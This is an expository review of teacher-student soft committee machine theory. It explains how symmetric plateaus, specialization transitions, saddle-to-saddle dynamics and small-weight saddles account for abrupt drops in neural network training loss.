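# How far teacher-student specialization theory explains abrupt transitions in neural network training

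## The teacher-student model and its specialization transition

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error, or loss, which is the average mismatch between the network's outputs and the right answers. The loss often falls smoothly, but in some runs it stays almost constant for a long time and then drops quickly. Modern networks show several abrupt changes of this kind. Some start to perform well on new data long after they have fitted their training data, which researchers call grokking. The loss of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can plateau before it falls. Some skills of language models also seem to appear all at once.

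In the 1990s, physicists solved a small model that undergoes an abrupt transition during training. In this teacher-student model, a student network learns from labels that a teacher network produces. The teacher's weights are fixed and known, so theorists can track what each part of the student has learned as well as the size of its error. For a while, every hidden unit of the student resembles every hidden unit of the teacher to the same degree, and the error stalls. Then, in a change called specialization, each student unit begins to match one particular teacher unit, and the error falls. How much specialization can explain about modern networks depends on the simplifications that made the model solvable.

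### The soft committee machine

Most of the theory concerns one architecture, the soft committee machine: a two-layer network that adds up the outputs of its hidden units, the units between input and output. The input ξ is a list of N numbers. Each of the student's K hidden units has a weight vector Jᵢ of the same length, forms the inner product xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ, and applies an activation function g to it. The output is the sum

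σ = Σᵢ g(xᵢ).

Training changes only the vectors Jᵢ; the connections from the hidden units to the output all have a fixed strength of one. The teacher is a network of the same type, with M hidden units, constant weight vectors Bₙ, inner products yₙ = Bₙ·ξ and output τ = Σₙ g(yₙ). If M equals K, the student can represent the teacher exactly, and the target is called realizable. Early work used a smooth S-shaped (sigmoidal) function, g(x) = erf(x/√2), because the necessary integrals then have closed forms. Later work often uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), g(x) = max(0, x), which is common in practice.

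Each component of the input is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one. The input distribution is the same in every direction, so all the structure in the task comes from the teacher.

Training uses one-pass stochastic gradient descent (one-pass SGD), also known as online learning. Each step takes a new example, computes the squared error ½(σ − τ)² on it, and shifts the student's weights slightly in the direction that lowers this error. Training never reuses an example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. The theory describes how the generalization error, the squared error averaged over all possible inputs, changes during training. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, point out that one-pass training only approximates image classification, where training reuses examples,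 but is close to current practice for large language models, where most inputs occur only once or twice.

### From weights to overlaps

A student with two hidden units and 10,000 inputs has 20,000 weights. The theory follows the inner products between weight vectors instead. Physicists call these overlaps, or order parameters, and there are three sets of them:

- Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ, between two student units (for i = k, the squared length of one vector);
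- Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ, between a student unit and a teacher unit;
- Tₙₘ = Bₙ·Bₘ, between two teacher units.

In the standard case, the teacher vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so T is the identity matrix. With two teacher units and two student units, three distinct entries of Q and four of R can still change, so seven numbers replace 20,000.

These numbers are enough to determine the generalization error. An input affects the two outputs only through the K + M inner products xᵢ and yₙ, and each inner product is a sum of N independent terms. If the inputs are Gaussian, such sums are jointly Gaussian too; for other independent inputs the central limit theorem makes them so as N grows. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero has no properties beyond its variances and covariances, and these are exactly the overlaps: xᵢ and xₖ have covariance Qᵢₖ, xᵢ and yₙ have covariance Rᵢₙ.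 The average of the squared error over all inputs is therefore a function of Q, R and T alone. For sigmoidal units it is

ε = (1/π) [ Σᵢₖ arcsin( Qᵢₖ / √((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Qₖₖ)) ) + Σₙₘ arcsin( Tₙₘ / √((1 + Tₙₙ)(1 + Tₘₘ)) ) − 2 Σᵢₙ arcsin( Rᵢₙ / √((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Tₙₙ)) ) ].

So far a large N has been a convenience. For the course of training it is essential. In 1995 the physicists Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, used it to turn SGD into a few differential equations. A training step moves Jᵢ by (η/N)δᵢξ, where η is the learning rate and δᵢ = g′(xᵢ)(τ − σ) is the error signal at unit i. The overlap Rᵢₙ then changes by (η/N)δᵢyₙ. This is a tiny amount, of order 1/N, and it depends on the random input. Over N steps the changes add up to something of order one, while their random parts largely cancel. In the thermodynamic limit, where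 N goes to infinity and the number of examples grows with it, the fluctuations vanish. The overlaps follow definite curves in the time variable α, the number of examples divided by N:

dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

The angle brackets stand for averages over the same Gaussian distribution as before, so the right-hand sides again depend only on the overlaps, and the equations form a closed system. Saad and Solla wrote out the averages for sigmoidal units in a companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*. The η² term comes from the squared length of the step and is negligible when the learning rate is small. Mathematicians have since made the reduction rigorous for networks with few hidden units. In numerical tests, Goldt, Advani, Saxe and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, found that the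 equations agree with a single SGD run from random weights. But the number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of hidden units, so the method suits narrow networks, and wide ones need other tools.

A Hermite expansion shows how the overlaps enter the error. It writes a function of a Gaussian variable as a sum of polynomials of rising degree (1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on), where the product of any two different polynomials averages to zero. Using the coefficients in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks* (Citton, Richert and Biehl, 2025), the expansion of ReLU begins 0.40 + 0.50x + 0.20(x² − 1). Zhou and colleagues use such an expansion to split the error by degree. For weight vectors of standard length, the part of degree ℓ depends on the ℓ-th powers of the overlaps, so an overlap of 0.01 enters as 0.01 at degree one, 0.0001 at degree two and 0.000001 at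 degree three. The low degrees therefore dominate early in training, when the student and teacher vectors barely overlap.

### A run with two student and two teacher units

Suppose the teacher and student each have two sigmoidal units, and the student starts with small random weights. In high dimension a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so all four entries of R start close to zero, at about 1/√N. The student's output also starts near zero, so its error is about 1/3 by the formula above.

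The error then falls quickly. Training first reduces the mismatch in the linear part of the activation, which depends on J₁ and J₂ only through their sum. This turns both vectors towards the direction halfway between B₁ and B₂ and does nothing to separate them. In Saad and Solla's general solution, applied to two units, this phase ends when all entries of R equal 1/√6 (about 0.41) and all entries of Q equal 1/3. The two student units are then identical, and the error is about 0.0116.

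This is the symmetric plateau. The early fall has already removed more than 96 percent of the error, so the later drop, however abrupt, affects only the small remainder. Adding units changes this proportion only slightly. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, scaled the outputs to make networks of different widths comparable. On that scale, the plateau error rises towards about 0.0075 as the teacher gets wider, compared with an error of 0.167 for a student with zero output.

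The error stalls there because the student is near a saddle, where the gradient of the error vanishes but some directions still lead downhill, as at the origin of the function x² − y². This saddle is the symmetric point, where the student's units are identical. Identical units receive identical updates from every example, so a perfectly symmetric student would stay symmetric forever. (Small starting weights can also create saddles, for a different reason.) Citton and colleagues computed the stability of the symmetric point for a ReLU student and teacher with two units each, where the teacher's second unit is the stronger. In this case, the overlaps first approach the point along several directions and then leave along an unstable one, so a run from random weights can come near it.

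The plateau ends because the starting weights are never perfectly symmetric. Straat and Biehl (2019), in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, followed a ReLU run in which R₁₁ and R₂₂ started at 0.001 and R₁₂ and R₂₁ at zero. All four climbed to about 0.52, and the difference between them became too small to see. Near this point the equations have exactly one growing mode, in which R₁₁ and R₂₂ rise, R₁₂ and R₂₁ fall by the same amount, and Q does not change.

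The asymmetry grows exponentially along this mode. For two sigmoidal units, Saad and Solla's formula gives a time constant of about 15.2/η, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the asymmetry grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 152N examples. The length of the plateau therefore increases with the logarithm of 1/(initial asymmetry). The error barely changes at first, because the growing mode has no first-order effect on it. The weights can thus change at a steady exponential rate while the error curve stays flat, which makes the drop look more sudden than the process that leads to it.

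Once the asymmetry is large, each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit. R₁₁ and R₂₂ approach one, R₁₂ and R₂₁ approach zero, Q approaches the identity matrix, and the error decays exponentially to zero. In another run, the first student unit may align with the second teacher unit instead. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged (permutation symmetry), so both outcomes are equally good, and the random starting weights determine which one occurs.

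### Specialization as a transition in the amount of data

Physicists also use the term "specialization transition" in an equilibrium theory that involves no training run. The theory considers all possible students at once for a given training set of P examples, and weights each student by exp(−βPεₜ), where εₜ is its average error on the training set. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) defines β as 1/T, where T is a training temperature, by analogy with the physics of heat, where the same formula gives the probability of a state from its energy. At high temperature, β is close to zero, and students with a large training error count almost as much as good ones. As β grows, the weight concentrates on the students that fit the data best. Physicists use this weighting to work out what a typical student looks like for a given amount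 of data.

Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, made the first such analysis for a finite number of hidden units, with smooth activations and at high temperature. With two hidden units, the typical student passes continuously from an unspecialized to a specialized state at a critical training set size, while with three or more the transition is discontinuous.

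In *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, Afanah and Rosenow (2026) studied a student and a teacher with the same number of ReLU hidden units, K, which is large but far smaller than the input dimension, N. They divided the outputs by √K and measured the data by α = P/(NK), the number of examples per adjustable weight, whereas in the training runs above α was the number of examples per input dimension. Until α reaches a critical value, the typical student is unspecialized and more data doesn't reduce its generalization error, which is 1/4 − 1/(2π), about 0.091, at any temperature.

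At high temperature, the threshold can be found by comparing two terms in the free energy, the quantity that the typical student minimizes. Let Δ be the overlap of a student unit with its own teacher unit minus its overlap with any other teacher unit. Specialized students are rarer than unspecialized ones, which adds Δ² to the free energy when Δ is small. They also make smaller errors, which subtracts αβΔ²/(2π). The two terms balance at αβ = 2π, about 6.28. With less data, the free energy is lowest at Δ = 0. With more, Δ grows from zero as the square root of the distance from the threshold, and the error falls linearly from 0.091. The transition is therefore continuous, and the error curve has a kink but no jump.

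For general temperatures, Afanah and Rosenow find a critical value of 2π/β + (π − 2)/2 examples per weight, which approaches 0.57 as the temperature goes to zero. The formula assumes replica symmetry, a condition on the structure of the set of good students, and they leave open whether this symmetry is stable. The high-temperature value is more reliable because a simpler calculation also gives it. In networks with many sigmoidal units, the transition is instead a jump, and the unspecialized state can persist as a local optimum after the specialized one has become better.

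Biehl and colleagues regarded the equilibrium transitions as the counterparts of the plateaus in online learning. The permutation symmetry among the hidden units breaks in both cases. But the equilibrium transition is statistical, meaning that the typical or best solution changes as data accumulate, whatever algorithm finds it. The end of a plateau in a training run is a dynamical escape, and its timing depends on how long the algorithm takes to leave a saddle. The two are easy to confuse in one-pass SGD because every step also adds an example.

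The training plateau and the equilibrium transition involve very different amounts of data. In the sigmoidal run at a learning rate of 0.1, the student uses 76 examples per weight to multiply its asymmetry by e, whereas Afanah and Rosenow's low-temperature threshold is below one example per weight. The two networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of this size suggests that the student on the plateau does not lack data. Inoue, Park and Okada's results in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* also suggest this. They replaced ordinary gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how strongly the weights affect the network's output. With two hidden units each in the student and teacher and a small enough learning rate, almost no plateau remained. A plateau in training also does not require a jump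 in equilibrium. Straat and Biehl's ReLU student stalled and then specialized, even though Afanah and Rosenow found a continuous transition for ReLU.

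## What the theory predicts and what a finite network can show of it

Suppose the loss of some other network, with no teacher in sight, stalls and then drops. Specialization explains the drop if four things are true of that network:

1. It has interchangeable units.
2. Training brings these units to a state in which they have not differentiated.
3. That state is unstable.
4. Leaving it produces the abrupt improvement.

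Almost every network has interchangeable units, so the first condition rules out very little. The other three concern a particular training run, and each can fail on its own. For example, the loss may stall for lack of data even though the units differ from one another throughout, or the units may differentiate while the loss hardly changes.

For the soft committee machine, theorists derived the whole chain from five assumptions:

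- **Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction.** The overlaps then determine every average in the equations.
- **Infinite input dimension.** One curve then describes every run with the same starting overlaps.
- **Few hidden units.** The number of equations stays small enough to solve.
- **A realizable target.** The error can then fall to zero.
- **One pass over the data.** Each new example is independent of the current weights, so the average over all inputs gives the expected step.

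### Three kinds of sharp change

Researchers use "phase transition" for at least three different things, and specialization during training is only one of them.

The equilibrium theory describes a statistical transition, determined by the number of examples. Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* that with few examples even the Bayes-optimal solution, the best possible given how the labels arise, is unspecialized. An experiment can test for such a transition by keeping the training set fixed and changing how the network is trained. The threshold should stay at the same number of examples if the network trains for longer, uses a different learning rate or starts with weights already partly aligned with separate teacher units.

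The timing of a dynamical escape depends on how the student is trained. Halving a small learning rate doubles the number of examples the student sees on the plateau, while a head start toward specialization shortens the plateau. In one-pass training, an experimenter can test whether a student lacks time or data by stopping the run on its plateau and training a second student, with a head start, on the examples used so far. If the second student specializes, the data were sufficient and the saddle was delaying the first student.

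The remaining possibility is that the network improves smoothly but the score counts only complete success. If a task takes ten steps and each is independently right with probability p, the chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰, which rises from 3 to 35 percent as p goes from 0.7 to 0.9. Rescoring the same saved networks with a continuous measure makes such a jump disappear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore makes the score part of the definition of an ability, and critics have explained some sudden skills of language models as effects of the score. The student's plateau is not such an effect, because it appears in the squared error, which is already continuous. A pass/fail score would still make a real escape from the plateau look more abrupt.

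### What would count as evidence

Before the drop, the student's units should be nearly parallel. On the plateau of the run with two student and two teacher units, each student vector has a cosine of 0.71 with both teacher vectors. Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, simulated ten student units learning from two teacher units. All ten first turned to the direction halfway between the teacher vectors and later split evenly between the two. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* reports the same sequence for four student and four teacher units with 784 inputs. A network trained on real data has no teacher, so researchers can only compare its units with each other.

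The theory also predicts the order of events. The asymmetry between the units, a, has no first-order effect on the error, so the error leaves its plateau only in proportion to a². When a has reached a tenth of its final size, the error has completed about one percent of its drop. The units should therefore separate before the loss falls or together with it. It would count against specialization if the units stayed alike during the drop or had separated long before it.

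The most demanding prediction concerns the length of the plateau. Let s be the length of the student's starting vectors. Their random overlaps with the teacher, and hence the starting asymmetry, are of size s/√N. If the asymmetry grows at rate λ, the plateau ends at about

α = (1/λ) log(√N/s) + constant.

For K sigmoidal units in both networks and a small learning rate, linearizing the overlap equations at the symmetric point gives

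λ = 2ηK / (π √((2K + 1)³(2K − 1))).

The time constant 1/λ rises from 15.2/η for two units to 28/η for four and 53/η for eight, so doubling the width nearly doubles the length of the plateau. The input dimension N and the size of the starting weights matter much less. With two units and a learning rate of 0.1, either a hundredfold increase in N or a tenfold reduction in the starting weights lengthens the plateau by 350 examples per input dimension. If α at the end of the plateau grew as a power of N, either the student would be leaving a different kind of saddle or the delay would have another cause.

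### Why a finite network has no exact transition

A true kink or jump in a curve is a non-analytic point, and no finite network can produce one in equilibrium. The network's average specialization in equilibrium is a ratio of two integrals over all possible weights, and both vary smoothly with β. As N grows, the integrals concentrate on the students with the lowest free energy, and the position of the free-energy minimum can change non-smoothly, as it does at αβ = 2π in the ReLU case. At finite N, students near the minimum still contribute, which smooths a kink into a bend and a jump into a steep slope. Zhao uses this pattern, in which every finite curve is smooth and only the limit is sharp, to define a candidate for emergence.

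By contrast, for smooth activations and any given starting overlaps, the drop at the end of a training plateau is smooth even in the thermodynamic limit, because the equations have smooth solutions. The drop becomes infinitely sharp only when training time α is divided by log(√N/s). In this rescaled time, the plateau ends near 1/λ, and the width of the drop shrinks to zero as N grows, because the drop lasts only a few time constants in α however large N is.

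Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (*Specialization of softmax attention heads*, 2026) conjecture that this happens in a model of attention heads, the interchangeable parts of a transformer that select which positions of the input to use. They call it a dynamical phase transition in the sense of statistical physics. Their argument is heuristic, but they checked it with 100 simulated runs per setting. As the starting weights shrank, the rescaled specialization times approached a common value, but their spread went to zero only when the dimension also grew, because at finite dimension the growth rate varies with the data. With images of handwritten digits, at a fixed dimension of 784, smaller starting weights again made the rescaled times more predictable, with a different value for each digit.

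This convergence is very slow. For two sigmoidal units, the starting asymmetry is a Gaussian random number multiplied by s/√N. The logarithm of its absolute value has a standard deviation of about 1.1 for any N, so the end of the plateau varies between random seeds by about 1.1 time constants, or roughly 170N examples at a learning rate of 0.1. Relative to the leading term of the plateau length, for s = 1, the spread is 24 percent at N = 10,000 and 16 percent at N = 1,000,000. It falls below 5 percent only when N exceeds 10¹⁹. The spread is smaller with more units. Four units have nine growing directions instead of one, which cuts the spread to about a quarter of a time constant.

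Experiments should show individual runs, because averaging over seeds turns abrupt drops at different times into a gradual decline. The theory predicts a wide spread of drop times, so such a spread is not evidence against an escape.

### How well the limiting equations describe finite networks

Three theorems bound the error of the infinite-dimension approximation. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* proves that, up to any fixed training time T, the overlaps deviate from the limiting curves by at most C(T)/√N on average. The proof requires fixed starting overlaps and a bounded activation with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU.

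Veiga and colleagues closed some gaps in this proof and made the bound more explicit. In the classical setting, the bound is proportional to e^(CT) log(K)/√N, so increasing the width K barely loosens it. Their theorem requires the right-hand sides of the overlap equations to change at a bounded rate with the overlaps. ReLU networks violate this condition wherever two weight vectors become parallel. Student units are parallel to each other on the symmetric plateau, and each is parallel to its teacher unit after specialization, so the theorem does not cover ReLU networks at either end of the transition.

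Arnaboldi and colleagues noticed that a small learning rate η is enough to make the bound small, even when the number of inputs N is small. With outputs divided by the number of units, the bound is e^(Ct) √(η/(KN)), where t is the number of steps multiplied by η/(KN).

None of these theorems covers the case that matters most here, a student that escapes from random starting weights. Its plateau lasts about log(N)/(2λ), which grows with N, but the theorems are useful only over a fixed time. Setting T to the plateau's length in the bound e^(CT)/√N gives N raised to the power (C/λ − 1)/2. Small deviations near the saddle grow at rate λ, so C cannot be smaller than λ, and the bound does not shrink as N increases. This is consistent with the spread between seeds, since chance differences of size 1/√N at the start grow to order one by the time of escape. Veiga and colleagues left open how random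 starts affect two-layer networks, noting that work on simpler models had found an additional training time of order log N.

Taken literally, the infinite-N limit gives the wrong answer. In that limit a random student has exactly zero overlap with the teacher, and Veiga and colleagues point out that the equations then keep it unspecialized forever. Theorists avoid this by setting a small starting overlap by hand. Straat and Biehl's ReLU run used 0.001, roughly the overlap a random student would have with a million inputs. In a finite network, the randomness of SGD can supply the asymmetry that specialization needs. Sagitova and colleagues derived that attention heads starting with zero overlap with the signal escape that state after little more than D log D examples, where D is the input dimension.

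Simulations agree well with the equations when both start from the same overlaps. Veiga and colleagues compared them for 1,000 inputs, eight student units and four teacher units, and the simulated errors followed the predicted plateau and drop. They chose the starting weights so that the initial overlaps were the same in every dimension. Sagitova and colleagues found very good agreement at dimension 10,000, where two heads learned their shared direction by a rescaled step count of about 1 and began to separate at about 10. To get this match, they had to give the equations the overlaps measured at the start of each simulation. These comparisons confirm the predicted path of a finite network, but its timing still depends on the random starting weights.

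The agreement arises because the input dimension drops out of the overlap equations when the learning rate is small enough to neglect the η² term. Dimension then matters only through the starting overlaps. Arnaboldi and colleagues started networks of several low dimensions from identical overlaps, and their errors followed the same curve. Infinite dimension is therefore probably the mildest of the five assumptions, since dropping it changes the starting point and adds some noise, while dropping any of the others can change the equations themselves. But the result depends on Gaussian inputs, so it may not hold for real data.

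What the theory predicts also depends on the learning rate. Veiga and colleagues fixed the number of units and scaled the learning rate as a power of N. If the rate falls as N grows, the noise from individual examples disappears. Zhou and colleagues work in this regime with wide networks. If the rate stays constant, part of the noise remains even at infinite N. If it grows, but more slowly than √N, noise dominates and the overlaps with the teacher never leave their starting values. If it grows even faster, the theorem no longer guarantees that any deterministic equations describe training.

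Veiga and colleagues also measured how quickly the student's final error falls with N when the labels are noisy. The theory predicts that the error falls as N^(−1/2) when the learning rate is proportional to N^(−1/2). The fitted exponents at three noise levels were −0.458, −0.494 and −0.497. For a learning rate proportional to N^(−1/4), they were −0.201, −0.295 and −0.201, a rougher match to the predicted −0.25.

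## Interchangeable units and small starting weights as separate causes of plateaus

In the soft committee machine, training stalls because the hidden units have become alike. Training can also stall because the weights are close to zero. In a network with two trainable layers, each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so if both layers start with small weights, neither changes much at first. Both causes produce a flat loss followed by a drop. They differ in what the units look like during the stall and in how the stall's length depends on the network's width, the data and the starting weights.

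### Saddles inherited from narrower networks

Both kinds of saddle come from solutions of narrower networks. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) gives the basic construction. The output weights now vary too, so the output is σ = Σᵢ vᵢ g(Jᵢ·ξ). The construction starts from a network at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. It takes one unit with weight vector J and output weight v and replaces it with two copies that keep J and have output weights γv and (1 − γ)v.

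Together, the copies contribute what the original did, so the output is unchanged for every input. The gradient is also still zero. For an output weight, it is the average of the error times g(J·ξ), which was already zero in the narrower network. For the weight vector of a copy, it is the narrower network's gradient times γ or 1 − γ. Since γ can be any number, one stationary point of the narrower network becomes a line of them in the wider one. The proof holds for any data and any target.

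Suppose the narrower network was at a minimum, and move the two copies apart by a small vector d in such a way that the output does not change to first order. The error then changes by

½ γ(1 − γ) dᵀA d, with A = v⟨(σ − τ) g″(J·ξ) ξξᵀ⟩.

If A has both positive and negative eigenvalues, some direction d always lowers the error, so the whole line consists of saddles. If all eigenvalues are positive, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles; if all are negative, the reverse holds. Fukumizu and Amari argued that a line with a stable stretch produces severe plateaus because the weights move toward that stretch, and the noise of single examples then moves them randomly along it until they reach the unstable part.

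Such stretches seem to matter mainly in very simple networks. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to five hidden units on a function of two inputs, and 10 to 30 percent of the runs ended on a stable stretch. When the units also had biases (trainable constants added to their inputs), almost all of these stretches disappeared.

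The symmetric plateau is a point on such a line. Splitting a single unit with an output weight of two at γ = ½ gives two identical units with output weights of one. If the teacher has two sigmoidal units, the best such single unit points halfway between B₁ and B₂ and has squared length 1/3. The student units on Saad and Solla's plateau have the same direction and length. The committee machine's output weights are fixed, so the student cannot move along the line.

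A wider network can also inherit a stationary point if the extra unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Fukumizu and Amari proved that these points are always saddles. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) points out that setting only the output weight to zero is generally not enough, because the gradient may immediately make it nonzero.

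*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) added constructions for particular activations. With ReLU, the copies can have different lengths, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its output weight leaves its contribution unchanged. In a linear network, which has no activation function, the extra unit can be any weighted sum of the existing ones.

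Zhang and colleagues then connected these points. When the learning rate is small, equal units stay equal, units with zero weights stay at zero, and proportional ReLU units stay proportional. Each condition defines an invariant manifold, a set of weights that training never leaves once inside. A network on such a manifold computes a function that a narrower network could also compute, and the narrower network's width is called the effective width. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a network leaves a saddle of effective width one and stays close to a manifold of effective width two. It then approaches the best solution on that manifold, which is another saddle of the full network. The process repeats, and the effective width increases with each drop in the loss.

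The fixed points and manifolds also exist in deep networks, and the "units" can be convolutional filters or attention heads. It is harder to establish whether training follows the manifolds. Zhang and colleagues address this with partly heuristic arguments for two-layer networks that start with small weights.

### Separation between directions and between units

In a linear network with several outputs, the early course of training depends on the matrix C of correlations between the target outputs and the inputs. A singular value decomposition splits C into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength (singular value) c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … . While the network's own output is negligible, every unit obeys

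dvᵢ/dt = C Jᵢ, dJᵢ/dt = Cᵀvᵢ.

Every unit's component along pair k grows at the same rate, as exp(cₖt). If the weights start at size s, the component along the second pair is only about s^(1 − c₂/c₁) when the component along the first reaches order one. For s = 0.0001 and c₂ half of c₁, that is 0.01. By then all the units point in nearly the same direction, with different lengths, so the network's effective width is close to one.

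*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution for two layers whose weights start balanced and already aligned with the pairs. For a pair of strength c, the learned strength w starts at w₀, follows dw/dt = 2(c − w)w, and reaches half its final value at time log(c/w₀ − 1)/(2c). With w₀ = 10⁻⁶, a pair of strength 1 gets there at t = 6.9 and a pair of strength 0.5 at t = 13.1. The network therefore learns the two pairs in separate stages, with a plateau in the loss between them.

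Other networks depend on the square of each unit's incoming weights. One example is linear attention, a simplified attention layer without the softmax function, in which each head multiplies two sets of weights, the keys and queries. Here the growth rate of a unit increases with its own size. The simplest equation of this kind is

dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t).

If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the larger one reaches 1 at t = 99. The smaller one is then at 1/(125 − 99), or about 0.038, so a lead of 25 percent has become a factor of 26. Under exponential growth, the lead would have stayed at 25 percent, with the smaller unit at 0.8. Starting both units ten times smaller widens the gap further, leaving the smaller one at 0.004 when the larger one reaches 1.

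In a real network, the leading unit stops growing once it has fitted all that a single unit can. The others are still near zero, and the loss plateaus until one of them outgrows the rest in the same way. In linear networks the data separate directions that all units share, whereas in linear attention unequal starting weights separate the units.

This difference affects whether specialization explains a drop. No unit specializes in the linear network, because every unit takes part in every stage and each drop adds a direction to all of them. In linear attention, each drop occurs because one head leaves a group of undeveloped heads. This is a form of specialization, although the heads, unlike the committee machine's units, never shared a learned function.

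### Tests of the two mechanisms

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues checked in simulations.

Adding units to a linear network had little effect on its loss curve, because all units grow along the same directions at the same rates. Adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus. With more random starting values, the largest ones lie closer together, so the next head is not as far behind. In the sigmoidal committee machine, by contrast, the symmetric plateau gets longer when the teacher and student widen together.

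Zhang and colleagues varied the relative strengths of the task's three directions. When the strengths were equal, all three directions grew together, so the linear network had only its initial plateau near zero. In linear attention, the plateaus became shorter but remained, because the heads still started with unequal weights.

Plateaus became gradually shorter as the random starting weights increased, but they can occur without small starting weights. A linear network that started with large weights in only a few directions, plus a small perturbation, improved at once and stalled later. It had started near an invariant manifold but far from any saddle.

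A test on handwritten digits supports the explanation for linear networks. Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell two digits apart, using one output per digit. The strength that governs the second plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but only 1.38 for the more similar digits 3 and 5, which had the longer second plateau. The abrupt drops in loss coincided with the growth of the first and second singular values of the weight matrix. A researcher who saw only the loss curves could easily mistake these drops for specialization.

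### Why the committee machine is different

In the runs Zhang and colleagues studied, training visited saddles where units had zero weights, proportional weights or, in linear networks, linearly dependent weights. These saddles did not belong to Fukumizu and Amari's general construction, in which copies of a unit have identical incoming weights. Zhang and colleagues also expect that networks with the S-shaped activation tanh generally lack saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the units' weights first align in one direction, as in a linear network. But tanh(2x) is not 2 tanh(x), so units with weight vectors of different lengths do not stay proportional, and no invariant manifold leads them to the next saddle.

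This seems to conflict with the classic plateau, since erf has almost the same shape as tanh and the committee machine does visit a saddle with identical units. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the committee machine, but one can infer from their theorems and the machine's training equations that the difference arises because its output weights are fixed at one.

When the student's vectors are small, each of them moves according to

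dJᵢ/dt ∝ vᵢ⟨τξ⟩.

In a tanh network with trainable output weights vᵢ, the vᵢ start as different small random numbers, so the units grow by different amounts, some in the opposite direction, and end up along one line but unequal. In the committee machine every vᵢ is one, so all units grow by the same amount in the same direction. The gap between J₁ and J₂ stays as small as it started while both vectors grow to a length of about 0.58, so they become nearly equal. Configurations with equal units form an invariant manifold for any activation, including erf, and the symmetric point lies on it.

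The same argument explains why the committee machine has no plateau at the start. Its gradient does not vanish when the student's vectors are zero, so zero is not a saddle. Its later plateau does not require small starting weights either, because training itself brings the units together. If the student's vectors start at length one, with 10,000 inputs, the leading term of the plateau length is still 4.6 time constants.

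Fixed output weights are probably sufficient for this kind of plateau but not necessary. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) study a tanh network with one input, two hidden units and trainable output weights. They locate its plateaus where the network computes either zero or the best fit that one unit could achieve, and the second case includes duplicated units. The claim about tanh, which Zhang and colleagues qualify with "probably", is therefore best read as describing what usually follows a small random start.

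### Escape times in deep networks

With more layers, small starting weights can delay training far more than symmetry does. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long a deep network takes to leave the saddle at zero when its first r layers start at a small size s and the other layers at normal size. A chain with one unit per layer and no activation function shows the reason. If all r small weights equal w, the gradient of each contains the other r − 1 as factors, so

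dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1),

where κ is the product of the remaining weights and Γ is the strength of the correlation between input and label. The table gives the time until w reaches 0.1, in units of 1/(κΓ).

| Small layers (r) | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

With one small layer, the starting size s hardly affects the time needed to leave the plateau. With two, the time grows as log(1/s), and with r ≥ 3 small layers it grows as s^(−(r−2)). Rawal and DeWeese proved that these scalings also hold for nonlinear networks with many units per layer, a single output and a smooth activation that is zero at the origin and has a positive slope there. Width, total depth and activation affect only the constant factor.

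They fixed this constant at one starting size and used it to predict the escape times at others. The predictions closely matched the actual times for up to six small layers. They also held on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, including for targets built from the class labels.

Bypassing layers has a related effect. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer linear networks from small starting weights, with a connection that skipped some of the layers. A network that could skip one layer learned much like a three-layer network, and one that could skip two learned much like a two-layer network, because the skipped layers could stay near zero.

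Only one layer of the committee machine starts with small weights, which is consistent with its quick start. If its output weights were also trainable and started small, training would begin with a delay proportional to log(1/s). The length of the symmetric plateau has the same logarithmic dependence, so measuring how the delay varies with s cannot separate the two causes. A power law would instead suggest three or more layers with small starting weights.

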